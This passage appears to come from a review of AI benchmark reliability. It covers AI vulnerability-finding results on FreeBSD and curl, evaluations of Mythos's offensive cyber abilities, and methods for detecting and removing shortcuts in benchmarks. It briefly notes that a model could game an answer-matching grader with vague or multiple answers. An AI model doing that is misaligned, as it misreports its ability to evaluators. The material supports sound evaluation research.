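The program then scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, with help from AI coding assistants. Some were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The model calls cost less than $100 in total, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

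The scan shows that small models can find real bugs without being pointed at the right function, but not that they can match Mythos. Fort does not say what share of the top 30 to 40 findings were false. People would have noticed the known FreeBSD flaw only if it ranked near the top of several hundred findings, and the test on the file containing it does not show that it would have. Fort also does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

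An outside attempt to repeat the result suggests that single runs are unreliable. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's program on about 50 files with two freely available models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that conclusion.

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security tools. All three concluded that the system around a model matters a great deal, and that system is what they sell. Anthropic had its own commercial interest in showing that its model was exceptional. These interests are a good reason to give more weight to the published counts than to the headlines, though they do not make the results wrong.

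### Epoch AI's reading

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which separates finding flaws from developing exploits, the working attacks that use them. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

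Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much less clear, partly because models already scored close to the maximum on every existing benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, so more searching could explain much of the rise. Epoch AI also cites AISLE's result with isolated code as a sign that earlier models were already good at discovery. AISLE's later scan supports that view better because it included a search.

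The software library curl is a test case that is both complete and heavily checked. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's maintainer describes receiving a report on a scan of its source code in May. According to Epoch AI, the scan found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. One alarm in five was therefore real, which is far better than the rate implied by the calculation from the repaired function. The low number of flaws is hard to interpret, because other AI tools had already searched curl and may have left little to find.

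Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in discovery probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. If so, AISLE's first experiment could not have detected the advantage, because it gave the models nothing to dismiss or rank.

Semgrep's later comparison on whole codebases, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, partly supports this. It covered flaws that let one user reach another user's data. Mythos ranked in the upper half for the share of its alarms that were real, but 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found. Semgrep warns that it graded Mythos by a different method from the other models, and that Mythos was searching for many types of flaw at once.

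### Descriptions, guaranteed solutions and missing defenders

Other cyber benchmarks describe the flaw, so the model does not have to search for it. For each of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, CyberGym gives a model a description and asks for an input that crashes the program. A crash counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version, so a model cannot score by triggering an unrelated bug. This rule can also understate a model's ability, because a model that finds a different real flaw gets no credit. Epoch AI's review notes that the instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts.

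ExploitBench and ExploitGym also supply descriptions, and they measure whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack. High scores are therefore evidence of an ability to develop exploits, but little evidence of an ability to find flaws. ExploitGym disables the standard protections against attack, which makes its tasks easier. But ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can lead to the result the test requires, so even a perfect attacker would score well below 100%, and Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks.

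A benchmark can hide the details of a flaw and still reveal that there is one. OpenAI runs a version of CVE-Bench, a test on web applications, without giving the model descriptions or source code. Every application in it has a known, exploitable vulnerability, so the model never has to conclude that there is nothing to find. The same is true of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because a solution is guaranteed, it is worthwhile to keep trying after many failures, and finding the text confirms success. Someone who examines ordinary software has neither advantage and may spend weeks on code with no serious flaw.

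In tests on simulated networks, the model has to do much of the searching that it skips when it is handed the vulnerable code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second network, which simulates industrial equipment. That failure is weak evidence of its skill with such equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers. Epoch AI reports that the version released in April completed this network in 3 of 10 attempts.

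The simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This makes them easier to attack than many real networks, though it doesn't give away the answer. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to the network, but that the tests cannot show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

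## Finding shortcuts by withholding or changing part of the input

Researchers used partial-input tests to find many of the shortcuts described so far. These tests withhold a necessary part of each item, such as its image or question. Other tests keep every part but change one.

### How to read a partial-input score

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The tester cuts every training and test item down to a chosen part, trains a new model on the shortened training items and scores it on the shortened test items. Testers of large language models often skip the training and prompt an existing model instead. Prompting shows what the model can already do with the partial input, but not what a model could learn to do with it.

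The score has two baselines, chance level and the majority-answer baseline, which is the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. Most answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2", so a text-only score of 50% on them would show that some answers are much more common than others, but not that the wording of individual questions hints at the answer.

The score with the full input matters too. For questions about traffic videos, *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) calculates the blind score minus chance and the gain from adding the video. A high blind score with little or no gain suggests a shortcut. If both figures are near zero, the model may be unable to do the task.

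Each test can only find artifacts in the part it keeps. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model recognises that a question about an image is unanswerable. In one benchmark, a simple classifier could identify the unanswerable questions perfectly from the text, because their makers had removed options or used standard templates. In another, a classifier could identify them perfectly from telltale masking in the images. Withholding the images would not have revealed the masking. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, withholds the question and keeps the image and options. That could show, for instance, whether the correct option tends to be the only one visible in the picture.

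Refusals can hide a benchmark's shortcuts by lowering the scores models get when the image is withheld. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Without the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7% and GPT-4o scored 3.4%, where chance was 20%. GPT-4o often refused to answer, and refusals counted as wrong. Refusals had less effect in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), where 28 models averaged 35.5% with images and 21.0% without. The models pointed out the missing image in only 9.2% of text-only responses, and excluding those responses would raise the text-only average to about 23%.

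Repeating the test helps separate shortcuts from luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and 6.6% with the images and videos removed. In three blind attempts, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. If each attempt had been a coin flip, about ten of 67 tasks with at least one pass would have had three. The repeated attempts give no sign of a stable group of tasks that can be solved from the text alone.

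### The test-set stress test

The standard procedure needs a training set, which many benchmarks lack, so Brown and colleagues train a model on the test set itself. Their stress test never scores a question with a model that has trained on it:

1. Remove the images or videos, leaving the questions and answer options.
2. Split the items into k groups, called folds (usually five).
3. Train a text-only model on k − 1 folds, including the correct answers.
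4. Score the model on the fold that was held out.
5. Repeat until each fold has been held out once, then average the scores over all the questions.
6. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

General knowledge contributes to both scores, so the difference between them estimates how much a model can learn from the test's own questions and answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a small language model. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Numerical answers earn partial credit. Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.

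| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice only | 25.5% | 39.1% | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench appear equally free of shortcuts in a plain blind test, since the untrained model scores about 25% on both. But training helps the model much more on VSI-Bench, because its template questions have regularities that a model can use only after seeing some of the answers. MMStar left out questions that language models could answer without the image, and then selected its final set by hand.

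The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. On MMMU, the gain is 5.4 points instead of −0.7 if the score is the percentage of questions where the model's top choice is correct. On CV-Bench, the gain varied from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the test. The trained scores also don't predict how an ordinary model would do, because it has not learned from the answers to the other questions.

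### Identifying the cue

A language model's gain shows that patterns exist but doesn't identify them, so Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were hand-made features, such as the type of object in the question and the typical answer for that type in the training folds. On questions about object size, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline based on the most frequent answers. The average size for each type of object, the cue described earlier, accounted for 97% of the total feature importance. The benchmark's makers could weaken this cue by choosing objects whose sizes vary more. Ceiling lights, for example, have a standard deviation of 56 cm, compared with 3 cm for dishwashers.

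The forest would find a false shortcut if one of its features were computed from the answer to the question being scored. A tester can check for this by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that no feature changes.

Items about the same scene should also stay in the same fold. Otherwise, the forest might learn from one question which object appears first in a video and use that to answer another question about the same video. That would exaggerate how well it predicts answers about new scenes. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions together, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mainly because of questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0, so most of what it had learned applied to other scenes.

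The two methods flagged mostly different questions. Of 200 VSI-Bench questions flagged by the language model, only 68 were among the 1,000 flagged by the forest, compared with about 39 expected by chance. A benchmark that passes one of these checks could still fail the other.

### Assuming an image and being told to guess

Many testers tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with asking the question as if the image were there. GPT-5.1 scored lower on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when they told it to guess. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it did better without that instruction in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. If the wording made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in 1,000.

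Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model answers as if it had an image, it makes up a description and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when guessing. The scores do not establish this, since the instruction to guess might just make the model more cautious or lead it to reason less.

The usual blind test can miss shortcuts. MicroVQA used a guessing prompt to find and remove questions with clues in their wording, yet GPT-5.1 later answered 44% of the benchmark correctly without images when its prompt did not mention that they were missing. A tester can run both prompts and treat the higher score as the better estimate of how much the text alone reveals the answers.

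### BenchMarker and inferred questions

A model that sees only the answer options can choose correctly by inferring the missing question or by following a surface cue. Balepur and colleagues designed part of BenchMarker, their tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, to distinguish the two. BenchMarker gives the options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model reasons step by step, chooses an answer and guesses the question. A judge model compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker reports a shortcut if the answer is right but the questions differ in meaning, and decides by majority vote among the three models. On 271 items that a researcher had also labelled, the best judge agreed with the researcher 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a judge that never reported a shortcut.

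On TruthfulQA, this rule lowers the apparent share of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure may be too low. Much of TruthfulQA is online, so a model might reproduce a memorized question instead of inferring it. A model could also choose an answer from a surface cue and then write a question that happens to fit. Even inferring the question can be a shortcut, as with the medical exam questions that models reconstructed from their options.

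The rule can also count lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two of them will be right on 15.6% of items. With three options, the figure is 25.9%, and with ten it is 2.8%. Luck could therefore explain all the shortcuts that BenchMarker reports for MMLU (12%) and for SocialIQA (23%), a test of social common sense with three options per question. Luck is less likely to explain the 31% on HellaSwag and the 12% on MMLU-Pro, although models that tend to make the same guesses will also guess right together more often.

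Balepur and colleagues found no sign that the reported shortcuts raise scores. On average across 12 benchmarks, ten models given the full questions scored 73% on the flagged items and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged items did not change the models' ranking. However, the comparison does not control for difficulty. The unflagged items include those whose questions the models could infer from the options, and these items are probably easy.

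### What a partial-input score leaves open

A model that can answer an item without the image or premise may still use that part when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI's pairs of premises and hypotheses. A classifier trained on only one of the two sentences scored 70%, while one trained on both scored 91%.

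Srikanth and Rudinger then picked items that a simple model had answered correctly from either the hypothesis alone or basic word patterns. They kept each hypothesis but rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field. When they moved the scene to the Sahara, the hypothesis followed from the premise.

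The classifier trained on both sentences averaged 73% on 300 edited SNLI items, and did about as well on 300 items from a related dataset. If it had relied on the hypothesis alone, it would mostly have repeated answers that the edits had made wrong. But its accuracy was 90% when the edit turned a contradiction into a hypothesis that followed, and only 42% when the hypothesis had previously been undecided. The classifier therefore used the premise often, but not reliably.

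A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts either, because some cues appear only when both parts of the input are present. Feng and colleagues built an example by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. The letters in the table stand for the code words, and each cell shows the correct answer for that pair.

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
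|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Follows | Undecided | Contradicts |
| **C in the premise** | Contradicts | Follows | Undecided |
| **E in the premise** | Undecided | Contradicts | Follows |

Every row and column contains each answer once, so a model needs both code words to determine the answer and has a one-in-three chance of being right with only one. A model given the full item can score 100% without understanding either sentence, but the code words would not raise the score of a model given only one sentence.

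Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this kind in the real SNLI. A classifier that read only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the items the first classifier had missed. They treat the noun as an artifact because it seems useless to a person, but it can sometimes help. In one of their examples the noun is "camera", which makes it a little less likely that the boy in the picture is crying.

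Shortcuts in questions about images often combine cues from the question and the picture. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched VQA v2 for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question and objects in the picture. If the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, the answer "tennis" is right 98% of the time. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules found used both the question and the picture. This share is inflated because there are more ways to combine words with objects than to use either alone, but for 92% of the questions, the most reliable rule that applied also used both.

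To test whether models depend on these rules, Dancette and colleagues set aside the 63,298 questions for which every applicable rule gave the wrong answer. One asks about the sport field in the background of a picture that contains a racket, and the answer is soccer. ViLBERT, the best model they tested, scored 67.8% on all questions and 39.2% on this set. Some of that drop may occur because unusual questions are harder. But ViLBERT also gave the same wrong answers as some of the rules, which is more direct evidence that it had learned those rules.

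### Replacing a part of the item

A tester can check whether a model uses an image by changing the image and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is better than deleting the image. A model that normally receives both an image and a question may behave strangely when one is missing, so its answer is weak evidence of what it does with a complete item.

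Elazar and colleagues' test replaces one part of an item with the same part of another item chosen at random. The correct answer for a hypothesis paired with a premise on an unrelated subject should be "undecided", so the test uses only items for which the model first gave another answer, and counts how often the model changes it. The researchers checked 50 of the new pairs in each dataset by hand and found that the correct answer had changed as expected in 92% to 100% of them.

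This test detects answers that depend only on the part that stays the same. Across ten datasets, Elazar and colleagues found that this dependence varied mainly with the data. Giving GPT-3 more solved examples raised its accuracy but made it less likely to change its answer after a swap. A model can pass the test without using the premise well, because it may only have to detect that the subject has changed.

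Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 medical questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that many models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images.

The scores also show that the models used the new images. If GPT-5 had ignored them and repeated its old answers, it could have been right only on the 16.7% of questions it originally got wrong. It scored 51.7%, so it must have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of questions. The remaining drop may come from learned links, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also be harder to interpret.

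### Changing the options or the layout

Shuffling the answer options can detect a preference for a particular letter or position, as well as memory of which letter was correct. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options for their 175 questions with the images removed, GPT-5 got ten fewer right, Gemini 2.5 Pro seven fewer and o3 eleven fewer. These drops are weak evidence, because shuffling with the images present raised GPT-5's score by eight questions, an increase that is probably mostly random variation.

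A model's score can stay fairly steady when the answer options are reordered, even if many of its answers change. In a larger test, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put the options of 70 video benchmarks in eight different orders. Qwen3-VL-8B's score varied by about 5 points between the best and worst orders on a typical benchmark, but its chosen answer changed on 37% of the items. However, shuffling the options can't reveal cues in their wording.

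Replacing the wrong options can reveal whether a model is using cues in the answer choices. Gu and colleagues replaced them with options from unrelated questions. When all four wrong options were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. The correct option was still there, so its wording alone could not have given it away. GPT-5 must have also used the original wrong options, or remembered the whole set. With the images, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% because unrelated options are easier to rule out, so only the version without images is useful as a test for shortcuts.

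Moving an object reveals responses that depend on the usual layout, such as a robot arm reaching for where a bottle normally stands. The tester has to keep the object's size and surroundings the same, or the new scene may be harder for other reasons. In the tests of CLIP-type models, this control removed most of the gap between centred and off-centre objects.

### Minimally edited pairs

A minimal pair is two nearly identical items with different correct answers, such as the flawed and repaired versions of the FreeBSD function. It exposes reliance on any cue the two items share, whether in the text, the image or the two combined. The Minimal Video Pairs benchmark applies this to questions about physical events. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, according to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). With two options per question, random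 guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs, while a model that always gives both videos the same answer scores zero. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports 40.2% for the best model at the time and 92.9% for people.

The edit can target one suspected shortcut. *TwinPast* (2026) tests whether models remember the earlier part of a video. It uses 350 pairs of videos with different beginnings and the same ending. The shared ending lasts at least five seconds, so a model that receives only the last four seconds gets identical input for both videos and can't tell which answer is correct.

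Minimal pairs do not rule out every artifact. For example, the editing might leave traces that a model could learn to recognise. Srikanth and Rudinger checked their edited items for simple word cues by running a classifier based on short word sequences. It scored only 16% on the SNLI items and 24% on the others, so the edits had not made the new answers easy to find from such cues.

### Running the tests in sequence

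Song and colleagues combined several of these methods in an audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. The audit had a series of levels, each giving models a little more of every item. They counted a benchmark as broken once the best score on restricted input came within five points of an ordinary score, usually that of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames of the video. The third level includes a version of the stress test by Brown and colleagues.

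| Level | What the models could use | Benchmarks that first broke here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Answer options | 17 |
| Text | Question and options | 13 |
| Pool | Other items and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Order | Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

A benchmark can break without containing a shortcut. If it is so hard that Gemini scores near chance, guessing will come within five points of Gemini's score. Song and colleagues note that many of the first-level breaks occurred where Gemini scored close to chance. A benchmark that breaks at the frame level may be a fair test of recognising objects but a poor test of understanding events over time.

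The frame-order results are more of a problem for benchmarks meant to test understanding of time. On six of 15 benchmarks whose makers claim they test reasoning about time, scores stayed above 90% of the full-video score when the frames were out of order.

Song and colleagues also conclude that newer benchmarks break earlier. Of those released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before the models received any visual input, compared with 19% of the older ones. They suggest this is because language models now write many of the questions and leave recurring patterns in the text. The evidence for a trend is limited, because only 26 of the benchmarks were released before 2025, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

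## Removing shortcuts from a benchmark

A benchmark's makers can delete the items that have a shortcut, pair each item with a near-copy that has a different answer, replace multiple-choice questions with free-form ones, or collect new items under tighter controls. Each of these changes also alters what the benchmark measures, so a lower score afterwards does not by itself show that the old score was inflated.

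### AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes the items that simple classifiers find easiest to predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of about 53,000 sentences in which a model has to work out which of two things a gap refers to. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on larger language and image datasets. It has six steps:

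1. Train a language or vision model on a small share of the items, use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, and set the training items aside.
2. Split the other items at random, train a simple classifier on one part and record its predictions on the rest.
3. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
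5. Delete a fixed number of the items with the highest scores, sparing any below a threshold.
6. Start again from step 2 with what is left, until too few items pass the threshold or the set reaches its target size.

The table shows the effect on SNLI, the set of premise and hypothesis pairs. The middle column is a control in which Le Bras and colleagues randomly cut the training data to the same size.

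| | Original | Random cut | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, lost 30 points, and having less training data explains only about 4 of them. But AFLite's classifiers use the whole item, so they cannot distinguish an item with a shortcut from one that is simply easy. People lost 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed some easy items. It also left some shortcuts behind, since the hypothesis alone was still enough to get the right answer 48.5% of the time.

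Better evidence that many of the deleted items taught shortcuts comes from a test by Le Bras and colleagues. They trained models on a milder AFLite selection and tested them on pairs whose hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise but does not follow from it. These models scored 46%, compared with 28% after training on all of SNLI and 20% after training on a random selection the same size as the AFLite one.

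Repeating the filter makes the test harder. RoBERTa scored 62.6% after Le Bras and colleagues filtered the items repeatedly, compared with 72.1% when they deleted the same number in a single pass. They count the lower score as the better result, though it could also mean that the repeated filter removed more easy items.

A filter works best against models similar to the one used to build it. When the numbers in step 1 came from an older network, RoBERTa still scored 78.9%. HellaSwag used a related method that replaced wrong endings a classifier could easily reject. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the first models scored 47% on HellaSwag and later ones 93%. HellaSwag's endings also kept the strong choices-only cues described earlier.

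### Iterative bias pruning and VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite to benchmarks with images or video. Their method, iterative bias pruning, scores each question using the text-only stress test. It repeatedly deletes a batch of the questions that the text-only model answers best and rescores the rest, stopping when it has used up a fixed budget or when no score exceeds a threshold. Rescoring is necessary because each deletion changes the patterns in the remaining questions. For instance, deleting most of the counting questions whose answer is "2" may make "3" the best guess.

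General knowledge also raises these scores, so benchmark makers who want to target only the patterns in their own test can rank the questions by how much the training improved the text-only model's answers.

Brown and colleagues produced the released benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with separate filters for each type of question rather than with this algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for that kind of object, and they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The score of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the videos and from 57.1% to 48.7% with them, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 points to 16.7.

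Random deletion at the same rate is the right control for this result. It doesn't favour any kind of question, so on average it leaves both scores and the gap unchanged. Repeating it shows how much the gap varies just because the test is smaller. Over ten random deletions of 54% of the questions, the gap averaged 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. The extra 4.3 points must therefore come from which questions the filters removed. The automated method, applied within each question type at the same rate, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points. A run that removed only 19.5% of the questions left the gap at 12.4 points.

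The benefit depends on the model. For Cambrian-S, a video model with an even higher blind score, the gap grew from 19.2 points to 26.0. The gap hardly changed for models with low blind scores, and for one of them it shrank by half a point. This makes sense if those models had not learned the shortcuts.

The filters also removed useful questions. The published averages imply that the fine-tuned model scored about 64% on the deleted questions with the videos and 56% without them, so the videos helped there too. Some shortcuts may remain, because Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the reduced set.

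They also tried the automated method on MMMU, where the stress test had found little to remove. Deleting 100 questions changed one model's gap from 6.7 points to 7.5, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random deletions. Without that comparison, the increase might have been mistaken for a small success.

### B-Clean and its selection effect

Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler filter, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models. The tester runs every model on the questions without the images and deletes each question that any model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. The table shows each model's score with images before and after filtering.

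| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 (25%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 (26%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 (23%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Luck accounts for much of the deletion, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' test of this rule. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right, which is enough to delete the question, is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A five-option benchmark with no shortcuts would therefore lose about half its questions, and a four-option one would lose 58%. The loss grows with each added model, and ten independent guessers would delete 89% of a five-option benchmark. WMDP-Bio Robust avoided most of this problem by deleting a question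 only if all three models were right.

After filtering, GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter can produce such a score even if the images don't mislead the model, because it keeps only questions that all three models answered wrong without the image. Suppose the wording of a question makes option B the most plausible, but the image shows that the answer is D. If all three models choose B without the image, the question survives the filter. If GPT-5.1 then receives the image but cannot interpret it, it will probably choose B again. A model that ignored the images and repeated its text-only answers would score zero. GPT-5.1's score reflects a mixture of repeated wrong answers, fresh guesses and questions on which the image helped.

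B-Clean also deletes many questions on which the image did help. GPT-5.1 answered 456 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them, so at least 185 of its answers changed from wrong to right with the image. It got only 37 of the questions that B-Clean kept right, so B-Clean deleted at least 148 of the questions where the image helped. A Gemini model must have answered those correctly without the image, perhaps by luck.

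Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering, and warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute. They report that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes are weak evidence because the gaps between the models were small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same two models swapped places, but they had been only eight questions apart out of 2,000 before the filter.

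*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* reduces the role of luck by taking confidence into account. Its first score counts a correct blind answer fully if the model puts all its probability on that option, and hardly at all if it spreads the probability evenly. A second score measures how much the video raises the probability of the correct answer. Together, the scores would keep a question that a model guessed correctly once but answers much more confidently with the video. A confident guess can still be right by chance, so this only reduces the selection effect.

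### Pairing items

Minimal pairs can expose a shortcut, as the repaired FreeBSD function did for code, and they can also repair a benchmark. *Yin and Yang* describes an early example with images. The makers of the 2015 dataset asked people to rearrange clip-art scenes so that the answer to a yes/no question changed. Before this, 93% of the questions in the test set had no matching scene with the opposite answer. Afterwards, 20% still had none, partly because the available clip art could not always produce one.

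VQA v2's paired photographs serve the same purpose. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) reports that one network trained on the older, unpaired data gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs and was right about both in 13.5%. After training on paired data, it was right about both in 17.7%.

Giving credit only for complete pairs matters here too. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that always giving the most common answer is correct for about half of the balanced clip-art questions but never for both questions in a pair. Uniform guessing still gets both answers right 17.8% of the time on *TwinPast*'s video pairs. The benchmark therefore also counts reversed pairs, in which each video gets the other's correct answer. Random variation produces correct and reversed pairs equally often, so only an excess of correct pairs over reversed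 ones is evidence that the model used the videos.

Balepur and colleagues recommend Winograd-style pairs for multiple-choice tests. One such pair is "The jug won't fit in the box because it is too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Both questions ask what "it" refers to, with the jug and the box as options. Each set of options appears twice with opposite answers, so a model that sees only the options scores exactly 50%. A filter like AFLite can undo this balance if it deletes one sentence of a pair and leaves the other.

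Contrast sets extend pairing to existing text. People make small edits to test items and label the results again. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out how often the edits should change the answer. In a simplified version of their argument, a share q of the items that contain some word have the answer "yes". The edits leave the word in place and change the answer with probability s. Among the edited items with that word, the share with the answer "yes" is then

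q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

If an edit is equally likely to change the answer or leave it the same, whatever the original answer was, a word that remains in the edited items goes with "yes" half the time, however often it did before, and no longer hints at the answer. If every edit changes the answer, a word that went with "yes" 80% of the time now goes with "no" 80% of the time. The edited items are then as biased as the originals, though the two sets balance when combined.

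Gardner and colleagues checked this on two contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, many words in the original questions were correlated with the answer "yes". The edits changed the answer a little under half the time, and nearly all of these correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit turned praise into criticism or the reverse, and the correlations between words and answers remained about as strong as before. The editors probably replaced words such as "great" with words such as "terrible", which also strongly hint at the answer.

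### Asking for free answers

Removing the answer options from a question also removes the cues they contain. In the method Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model, the grader, then checks whether the first model's answer means the same as a reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check answers by fixed rules. They used Scott's π to measure how closely each grading method agreed with the program, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 meaning agreement by chance. A grader with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Scores from a multiple-choice version of the same problems reached 0.26, mainly because the model could pick the right option for many problems it could not solve without seeing the options. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached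 0.98 as a grader when given the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

For questions with answers in words, people graded responses to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The best graders agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Small errors remain, and they play a part similar to guessing. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, the reported accuracy is

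a(1 − m) + (1 − a)w

A model with no relevant knowledge would score 5% with a grader that accepts one wrong answer in 20, compared with 25% from guessing among four options. But w, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, may rise once developers try to raise their scores. A model could give a vague answer, or list several so that the grader might accept one. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the grader.

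The main drawback of removing the answer options is that many questions must be dropped, because they make no sense without the options or have several right answers. Dropping these questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and technology questions. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by over 20% when models had to write their answers, and the best model scored about 60%. The ranking of some models also changed. As with the medical exam questions, the fall in accuracy does not measure how much the options revealed about the answers.

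Letting models answer freely instead of choosing from options does not remove shortcuts in the question. The numerical questions in VSI-Bench have no options, but Brown and colleagues' text-only model improved from 24.0% to 46.0% on them after training on other questions from the benchmark. This gain was larger than its gain on the multiple-choice questions.

### Collecting new items

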